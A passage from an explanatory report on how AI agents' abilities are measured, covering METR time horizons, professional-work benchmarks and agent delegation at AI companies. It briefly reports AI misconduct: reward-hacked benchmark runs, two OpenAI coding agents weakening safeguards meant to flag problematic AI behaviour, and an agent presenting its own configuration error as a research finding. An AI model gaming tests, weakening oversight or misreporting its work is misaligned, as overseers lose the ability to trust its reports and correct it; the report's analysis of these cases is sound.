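With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.8 hours, much closer to the measured 1.5.

A declining failure rate could mean that early work on a task makes later work easier. An agent that has understood the files and got the tests running may be less likely to fail in its fifth hour of human-equivalent work than in its first. The decline could also mean that agents correct some of their early mistakes, as in the recovery formula from the section on errors.

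It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in his original paper. Suppose an agent never fails on half of the tasks and has a half-life of two hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 80% at 1.5 hours and 51% at 12 hours, almost exactly the measured pair, even though its failure rate on any given task never changes. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others, which suggests that at least part of the decline comes from this mix. If so, an employer could find out which jobs the agent handles well and give it only those.

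People's failure rates decline even more. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would put their success rate at 6% by 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Hamilton's k for people is about 0.37. The steeper decline may be because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, or it may come from combining the results of people with different skill levels.

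For paid work, the choice of curve matters most at high success rates. With a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the constant rate gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes, and the logistic curve from the worked example gives 44 seconds. Hamilton thinks even the logistic curve makes agents look too reliable on short tasks, because its error rate falls to zero where real systems still make occasional random errors. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. The logistic curve fits slightly better overall, so the data are not enough to show which curve is right. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

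The gap between the horizons also affects how long an employer has to wait for more reliable agents. If the 80% horizon remains an eighth of the 50% horizon, it is three doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would complete tasks of a given length 80% of the time about 11 months after they first completed them half the time.

### Few long tasks and estimated times

METR's critics have focused on the top end of the scale, where there is the least data. In the original results, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* said there was not enough data for reliable conclusions. Time Horizon 1.1 doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the rest were estimated. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen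 and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the human times across the whole suite are estimates.

METR acknowledges that its time horizon estimates for individual models are uncertain but is more confident in the trend. If the tasks in its suite are unusually easy for AI, it will overestimate every model's horizon, but the doubling time will hardly change.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates a task's length, raised horizons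 by 28% to 47%.

However, an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler says that if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and that the public data are not enough to check this. Kwa and colleagues may have found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, perhaps because its time estimates were too low for the easier problems.

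Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but part of the increase from a few minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less improvement than the chart suggests.

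Some apparent successes are the result of reward hacking. METR searches for these runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, then has several people review the suspicious ones and rescore them if necessary. For Time Horizon 1.1, it also fixed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. The top of the scale has only 186 runs, six on each of 31 long tasks, so rescoring 12 successes as failures would lower the success rate there by more than six percentage points. A strong model's published horizon therefore depends partly on what reviewers consider cheating.

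### People new to the job and clean tasks

METR's human times come from people who had never seen the project before, and who are slower than someone who works on it every day. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

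METR advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by an experienced employee. On METR's own code, agents did about as well as their horizons predicted when researchers measured task length by how long contractors took, but worse than predicted when they used maintainers' times. A horizon based on newcomers' times would overstate how much of the day's work an agent could take over from a bookkeeper who has closed the same firm's accounts for years.

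The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. Their instructions are complete, a program can check the result, and the agent doesn't have to work with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on both. Work that passes an automatic check may still not be usable. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

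METR has extended the method to other fields and found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting points. A critic replying in Transformer, a publication about AI, objected that the other benchmarks have the same faults. According to the critic, many of their figures for how long humans take are also guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and developers train their models intensively for all of them. If so, agreement between the benchmarks adds little evidence for the trend.

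Evidence from inside AI companies supports the view that real work is harder for models than METR's tasks. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' own data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's.

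The extrapolated figures are predictions of what METR would measure, based on models' scores on Epoch AI's index. A large gap is also less damaging to METR than Naam's title implies, because METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on the trend. METR's messiness test found no such slowdown on harder tasks, but its data ended in early 2025.

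### Freelance projects

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. On the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, agents do not succeed less often on projects that take humans longer. In METR's formula, that corresponds to β = 0, so the success rate is the same for every task length and never crosses 50%.

Agents have rarely succeeded on these projects, and a low success rate has little room to fall, which is one reason to be cautious. Still, the variety of freelance work is a plausible explanation. METR's tasks are mostly software problems, so a longer one usually means more of the same kind of work, while freelance projects differ in the skills and programs they require. An agent might write a long report well but fail at a short 3D design job because it cannot operate the software.

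Task length did predict success in OSWorld 2.0, where every task involves using a computer. The time a person needs for a job may therefore predict an agent's success among similar jobs but not across different ones. If so, a firm deciding what to give an agent would learn more from the agent's record on each kind of job than from how many hours the job takes a person.

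## Tests on professional work

Several research groups have built tests from the work of lawyers, designers, analysts and other professionals. Brand and Burnham reported in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the best scores on three of these tests in February 2026 were 74%, 30% and 4%. The tests differ in where the work comes from, what the agent receives and what counts as success, so none of these scores measures the share of professional work that AI can do.

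| Test | Source of the work | What the agent receives | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | 1,320 tasks by experts in 44 occupations | Full instructions and only the files it needs | Experts rank its work at least as high as a professional's, without knowing which is which |
| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | 480 tasks by bankers, consultants and lawyers | Full instructions and a cluttered file system | A language model finds the facts listed in a rubric |
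| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI) | 240 projects, mostly past freelance jobs | The brief and the input files | Human evaluators think a reasonable client would accept it and that it is as good as the professional's |
| Agents' Last Exam (UC Berkeley) | 1,490 assignments from over 250 professionals | The assignment, with a screen and a command line | Complete and correct, with no partial credit |
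| Epoch Automation Reports (Epoch AI) | 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work | About as much context as a new employee gets | Every item on the rubric for human staff |

### Office tasks and the expert's version

To choose GDPval's tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, and each task went through about five rounds of human review.

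In one task, the agent must prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. It receives the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns an Excel file. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

An expert in the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks unlabelled versions of the work. For the first results, each model did 220 of the tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because the writing could hint at which model had produced it. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

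Claude Opus 4.1 did best in those first results, from September 2025, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

These figures should be compared with the score a second, equally good expert would get, rather than with 100%. If graders called 14% of the comparisons a tie, that expert would win 43% of the time and win or tie 57% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that level, since graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the human expert's.

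A model's win-or-tie rate can be much higher than its win rate, so it matters which one a headline uses. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, won or tied 71% of comparisons, three points below the 74%, but won only 50%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both rates. The 74% predates the current models, which would probably score higher. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already beaten GPT-5.2 by a wide margin on a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. But that version uses Gemini 3 Pro to compare models with one another and includes no human work, so it can't produce a win-or-tie rate.

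#### Differences by file type

The first results varied widely with the type of file the task required. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Opus 4.1 a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder suspects that neat layout swayed the graders. If so, the overall scores overstate the quality of the models' content.

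That may be part of the explanation, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations and involve different work. Their formatting experiment shows that appearance has some effect on the results. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. The researchers wrote a general prompt instructing it to convert its files into images and inspect them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points.

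Those five points came from care and presentation, but a client who receives a PDF full of black squares has a real complaint.

The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they failed to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not deliver it. In the invoice job, for example, the memo would refer the finance director to a missing spreadsheet.

#### What GDPval leaves out

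The test covers self-contained work on a computer. It excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or conversations with other people. The instructions include the full context, and models did worse when given less of it.

Web access creates another problem as the test ages. More than half of the tasks involve research, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market for the first half of 2025. A model can now look up what happened, which the expert could not do.

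### Cluttered files and pass-or-fail grades

In APEX-Agents, finding the right files is part of the task. One assignment is to calculate the present value of payments to shareholders if a company converts to a real estate investment trust, a type of company that owns property and passes most of its income to shareholders. The file system contains the company's documents and an Excel sheet for the calculation, along with duplicates, half-finished work, and files about unrelated companies and projects. The agent cannot access the web. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer, and the rest require a file. A language model checks the facts in each response against a rubric.

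In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 30%. The tasks take a professional about two hours on average, so length doesn't explain why they are harder than GDPval's, but the clutter probably contributes. In the invoice job, similar clutter would be a shared drive that also holds last November's documents, a second copy of the ledger and another firm's credit notes. An agent could then pick the wrong sixty documents, and its work would be wrong even if it matched them perfectly.

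However, Mercor also used language models during review to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. The 30% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a junior banker's work an agent could do.

Agents' Last Exam uses longer assignments and a stricter passing rule. UC Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence built it to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the assignments come from 55 industries and would take a person hours to weeks. Examples include preparing a legal filing, building a financial model and designing a part for manufacture. An agent passes only if its finished product is complete and correct.

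The best system in the original results, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 26.2% of assignments. On the hardest tier, where an agent must track many steps over a long stretch of work, it passed 8.6%, and the average for all systems was 2.6%. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed every assignment in that tier. More computation did not reliably help. One configuration used 763 million tokens, cost $630, and passed 2.9%.

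A separate account, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, reports 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's figure covers only the tasks it answered itself, because it refused some under Anthropic's safety policies. The two accounts differ by more than two points on GPT-5.5, so the one-point gap between the models is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

The newest models score about 47% on version 1.1 of the exam, so the figure of one task in four is already out of date. Some of the rise may come from differences in tasks or grading between the versions rather than from better models.

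Even if they do, the underlying improvement could be smaller than a near-doubling suggests, because all-or-nothing grading magnifies small gains. If each assignment has 20 independent requirements and an agent goes from meeting each one 93% of the time to 96.5%, its pass rate rises from 23% to 49%.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to how GDPval and Agents' Last Exam select their fields. They argue that AI's impact is very unevenly distributed, and that many tasks don't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they think the best models matter most, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and deliberately excludes government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it despite doing badly at software engineering. GDPx is useful for tracking the most expensive models,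 but less useful for measuring how much ordinary office work agents can do, because it omits much of that work.

### Projects that clients had paid for

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of past projects that clients had already paid for. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They added some projects from other sources and filtered the collection down to 240. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200).

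After filtering, the set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leans toward design, video, audio and 3D models. The researchers excluded back-end programming because evaluators had to be able to inspect each project in a web browser. They also excluded physical work, projects that require talking to people, and services whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

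Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. Outsiders can't easily check the judgments, because 230 of the projects are private. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info" in its collection of benchmarks.

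#### From six projects to thirty-eight

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Fable 5.

Part of this rise came from better working conditions. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. They now have up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when the project needs one, and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. The agents behind the July results also used the worker-critic loop. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked under these conditions, inside Claude Code, so the difference between their scores comes mostly from the model or from Fable 5's higher spending limit. Models newer than Fable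 5 have come out since July and could probably score higher than 15.8%.

One project shows how an agent can improve a lot and still fail. A client wanted to see an engagement ring with a marquise cut, a pointed oval, instead of its rectangular emerald cut. The agent received a reference photo with a table of specifications and had to produce a new 3D model of the ring and photorealistic images in rose gold and yellow gold.

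Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but up close, the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety calls them low-effort and unprofessional. It also shows Fable 5's animated advertisement for a tree-care company and its floor plan with images of a redesigned bathroom, and says a client would not have accepted any of the three as finished work.

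#### The automated judge

The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted far more of GPT-5.5's projects than people did, although researchers had calibrated it against human decisions. They adjusted a single threshold until the judge's acceptance rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used the judge on two models that were not part of the calibration.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
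|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as human evaluators did (rank correlation 0.90), so it may be good enough for tracking which models are ahead.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's weakness at operating professional software, but that alone does not explain why the judge did well on earlier models. It may have done well because their failures were obvious, while newer models produce work that looks finished until someone opens the underlying file. If so, a firm that calibrates an automatic checker on one model's output should recalibrate it with human reviewers when it moves to the next model.

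OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agree with one another. But agreement on individual comparisons does not rule out the kind of error that affected the Remote Labor Index judge. A grader with a slight bias toward one model on every task could agree with experts quite often and still distort that model's score. APEX-Agents relies entirely on a language model for grading, which Brand and Burnham consider reasonable because its rubrics consist of relatively objective facts.

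### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho tested agents on three tasks from the staff's regular work.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code built a working site, but its predictions differed greatly from the real model's. Next, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments from Ho, the article still contained so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and newsletter, which usually takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor was over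 the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular test. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task, without human help.

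*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. A person would have had to revise or reject every piece of work they produced. The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 made a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow.

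In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. As with the misread credit note, the mistake came early and the later work was consistent with it. Someone who read only the final report would have had to check the experiment's settings to discover that the finding was false.

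Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the items they meet may be the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

The finding that no task was ready to hand over excludes one that was, making basic charts. Epoch AI dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates the step in its daily work. If researchers keep removing tasks that AI can do, scores on the remaining tasks can stay low even as staff hand over more work.

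Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. The test covers only a few tasks from one unusual employer, whose staff write about AI. But it applies a standard that the employer uses for its own staff, which few other tests do.

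### Why the same models score so differently

The gap between tests persists when the model stays the same. GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts in 71% of comparisons on GDPval but had an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the agent's work with a professional's. In both, the agent receives the information it needs and no clutter, so missing context and messy files can't explain the gap.

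The length of the work does not explain it well either. Freelance projects take about four times as long on average, but agents are no less likely to succeed on the longer ones.

Weak scaffolds held agents back in the early freelance tests. One problem was the one-hour limit, and another was a scaffold that steered agents toward a separate video generator, which had trouble rendering written words. But Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with the main improvements in place.

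The most likely remaining explanation is the kind of work and how strictly people judge it. An agent can make a spreadsheet or a slide deck by writing a short program. To make a convincing ring or animation, it has to see what is wrong with the picture and fix it, often in software built for a person with a mouse. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline ones. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes.

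This is compatible with GDPval's results by file type, where models did better on presentations than on plain text. A 3D model of a ring has to look right from every side and match the specifications, which is harder than arranging text and charts sensibly on a slide.

The causes are harder to separate for APEX-Agents, where the clutter, the deliberately difficult tasks and the scaffold could each lower the score. The scaffold gives the model 79 tools and makes it manage which are in its context window. Many of these tools only wrap common programming libraries that models already know how to use. Brand and Burnham suspect that a scaffold such as Claude Code would do better. Nobody can say how much of the missing 70% is due to the models until someone runs the tasks with both scaffolds.

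Context matters most in Epoch AI's tests, where an agent has to work out, partly from examples, what Epoch AI considers a good chart or a useful experiment. A GDPval task would state most of this in the instructions. If the invoice job were a GDPval task, the instructions would probably include the fact that one supplier labels its credit notes "CN", rather than leave the agent to discover it.

The scoring rule can change a result as much as any of these. Fable 5.1 and Astra met 65% of the rubric items in Epoch AI's October test, but the same work would have scored zero under the all-or-nothing rule of Agents' Last Exam. The 65% is closer to the share of a draft that a colleague could keep, while the zero means that none of the drafts could be sent out without a colleague's help.

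Even the ranking of models depends on the test. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, while Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects. Refusals and spending limits may account for some of the difference, but a firm that makes product videos and a firm that drafts contracts could reasonably choose different models.

### Useful assistants and replaced workers

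Brand and Burnham expect agents that score higher on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful in practice, but mainly as help with separate tasks. In all three, the agent receives one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in one set of results. An employee usually has to find out what the client or manager wants, ask questions, respond to comments and keep the company's policies in mind. Even a perfect score would not show that an agent can do that work. Brand and Burnham think agents with perfect scores would change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

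Ho added that a job can change as AI takes over parts of it. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If a model wrote better ones, the staff would still have to understand them and ask good follow-ups during the recording. Ho gave agents about an even chance of doing all three of his tasks by early 2029, but did not expect to lose his job by then.

The limited economic effect of AI so far seems to support this view. GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval, yet Ho wrote in February 2026 that the economic effects remained muted. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because the savings are modest as long as someone has to find and fix the mistakes in every piece of work. Once the work is reliably good enough, they argue, people hand over the whole task, as Epoch AI partly did with its basic charts. If so, steadily improving scores could have little economic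 effect for a while and then a large one.

But slow adoption would produce the same pattern even if GDPval measured ability perfectly. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms had to change their procedures first. They designed GDPval to measure what models can do before the effects show up in economic statistics. A few months of little economic change after a model reaches parity are therefore weak evidence against the test. Epoch AI found stronger evidence when it gave agents its own work. Adoption was not an obstacle there, and the results still fell short.

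The Remote Labor Index is a partial exception to Brand and Burnham's argument. Freelance clients often want one finished product, and an agent that delivers it has replaced a paid commission, even if it could never hold the freelancer's job. The index's 15.8% is therefore closer to a measure of replacement than GDPval's 74%, at least for projects where the client can write a complete brief and doesn't need to talk to anyone during the work. But the index counts every project equally, and half of them cost $200 or less while a few cost thousands, so the share of freelancers' income at stake could be quite different.

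## Agents in software engineering and AI research

Programmers were among the first professionals to hand much of their work to agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures on the share of their own engineering and research that agents now do. The figures range from about 12% to over 90%, mainly because the companies count different things.

### Why software came first

Programmers work mostly with text, including code, error messages, manuals and commands, so agents writing software rarely need the screenshots and clicks that slow them down in office software.

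Many software projects also come with automatic tests, which compare a program's output for a known input with the expected output. These tests serve as verifiable rewards in training and let an agent check during a job whether a fix has worked. Bookkeeping has some similar checks, such as whether a ledger balances, but a ledger can still balance after someone has mistaken a credit note for an invoice.

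Mistakes in code are usually easy to undo. Programmers keep their projects under version control, which stores every earlier version of every file. An agent can work on a separate copy, called a branch, and its changes reach the main version only when someone merges them. If the work is bad, the programmer can delete the branch. A payment to the wrong supplier or a newsletter sent to ten thousand people can't be undone this way.

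This protection depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and it covers only the code. A secret key that an agent publishes stays exposed after the agent deletes it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Restoring the old code is easy, but it does not identify any problematic behavior that went unflagged in the meantime.

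Training data is plentiful too. Public software projects contain both finished programs and records of how people repaired them: the problem report, the discussion, the fix and the tests that confirmed it. SWE-bench's problems come from such records. By contrast, companies don't publish their month-end reconciliations or the earlier drafts that contain mistakes.

The people who build language models are programmers, which probably helped too, because they can judge a model's code themselves and they use the product all day. Nobody has measured how much each of these advantages contributed, and they are hard to separate because most software projects have all of them.

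Other professions have since adopted agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyzes the use of Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and originally designed for software development. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among people who were not software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Inside OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Token counts measure how much people use agents, but not the quality of the resulting work.

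### Code that passes its tests

A passing test shows only that a program gave the expected result on the inputs tested. That is why maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected about half of the passing solutions in METR's March 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified.

The bug in the manufacturer's invoice program shows how this can happen. The right fix was to subtract every document labelled "CN". Suppose the agent had instead told the program to subtract any document worth exactly $1,200. November's total would come to $212,400 and the tests would pass, but the program would go wrong again at the next credit note. A maintainer who read the change would see the problem at once.

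Other faults do no harm at first. An agent might write a new function for something the project can already do, rearrange files unrelated to the problem, or leave out a test that would catch the same bug if it came back. Whoever changes the program next then has more to read and more chances to make a mistake.

If maintainers rejected half of Claude Opus 4.5's passing solutions on SWE-bench, its score would drop from 80.9% to about 40%. That would understate its usefulness, because a developer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and submits a better version, while an agent taking the benchmark submits once and gets no comments. Some of the rejected changes may need only a few minutes' work.

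The finding is more troubling for training, because if developers reward a model only for passing tests, a passing change that maintainers would reject gets the same reward as one they would accept. More training of that kind could raise the benchmark score for years without narrowing the gap between code that passes the tests and code that maintainers would accept.

### How OpenAI's agents do on delegated research

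Staff at an AI company mostly give agents problems without hidden tests or an answer key. On November 18, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often agents complete such tasks with no human help. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October rates imply a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, up from about 50 minutes in March, when fitted to METR's curve using the middle of each band. That is far below the work week that recent models can manage on METR's own tasks. Some of the difference may come from the work, which is done in a large private codebase and often has no clear endpoint. Some comes from the scoring, because a task that needed one short correction from a researcher does not count as unaided.

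#### How OpenAI decides what succeeded

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026). An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. The company excluded cases with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It has since updated the method, so some of these details may not apply to the November figures.

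Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, of which 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 can't be classified either way. The reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The classifier can also be wrong about the cases it does classify. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, and a research result can similarly look finished when it isn't.

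In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention by a researcher. An agent that succeeds with occasional help can still save a lot of time, but somebody has to monitor it, so it cannot be left to run overnight.

#### What researchers choose to delegate

Success rates roughly doubled between March and October, but OpenAI warned against concluding that the agents became twice as good, because researchers may also have changed what they delegate.

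The agents' results on different kinds of work show how large that effect could be. From August 1 to October 18, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which is the software that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated one monitoring task for every four serving tasks, the overall success rate would be

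0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%.

If they switched to equal numbers of each, it would be 52%, although the agents had not improved at either.

The bias could also go the other way. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on. If they began with the easiest two-hour tasks and moved on to harder ones once those worked, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. OpenAI could test this by giving the October agents a sample of the March tasks. Without such a test, the doubling shows that delegation works better than it did, which is what matters to a research manager, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the models.

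#### Monitoring and serving

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research down into more than sixty tasks, and OpenAI used this list to classify its agents' work in September. Epoch AI defines monitoring as watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back to a healthy state. A training run can occupy many chips for weeks, so a fault that nobody notices overnight is expensive.

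Still, the 79% success rate may be less impressive than it sounds. If nothing goes wrong during most of the periods an agent watches, it could usually be right by always reporting no problems. A single success rate doesn't show what share of real faults the agent catches or how many false alarms it raises, and a research team needs to know both.

The 25% for serving code is more surprising, since agents are supposed to be best at programming. Such code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on many chips at once, and some of its faults appear only under heavy traffic, so a quick test on one machine would not reveal them. If this explains the result, agents' advantage in software depends on quick tests and does not extend to all programming work.

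### Timing developers with and without AI

Agents with a high success rate may still not save time, because a developer may spend longer explaining a task and correcting the result than doing the task by hand. A randomized trial is the most direct way to find out whether agents save time.

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

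The trial, which is often cited as evidence that AI does not help programmers, tested tools that are now almost two years old on programmers who had the least to gain from them. Someone who has maintained a project for years doesn't need help finding the right file, and can often fix a bug in the time it takes to describe it.

By February 2026, METR had changed its view. Its *Progress Report* (2026) said new data suggested that more recent models speed developers up materially, but METR could not say by how much because the trial had stopped working properly.

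The main difficulty was that some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. They declined to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, so the measured saving is only 8%. As the tool becomes more useful, developers withhold more tasks, and the trial underestimates the saving by a wider margin.

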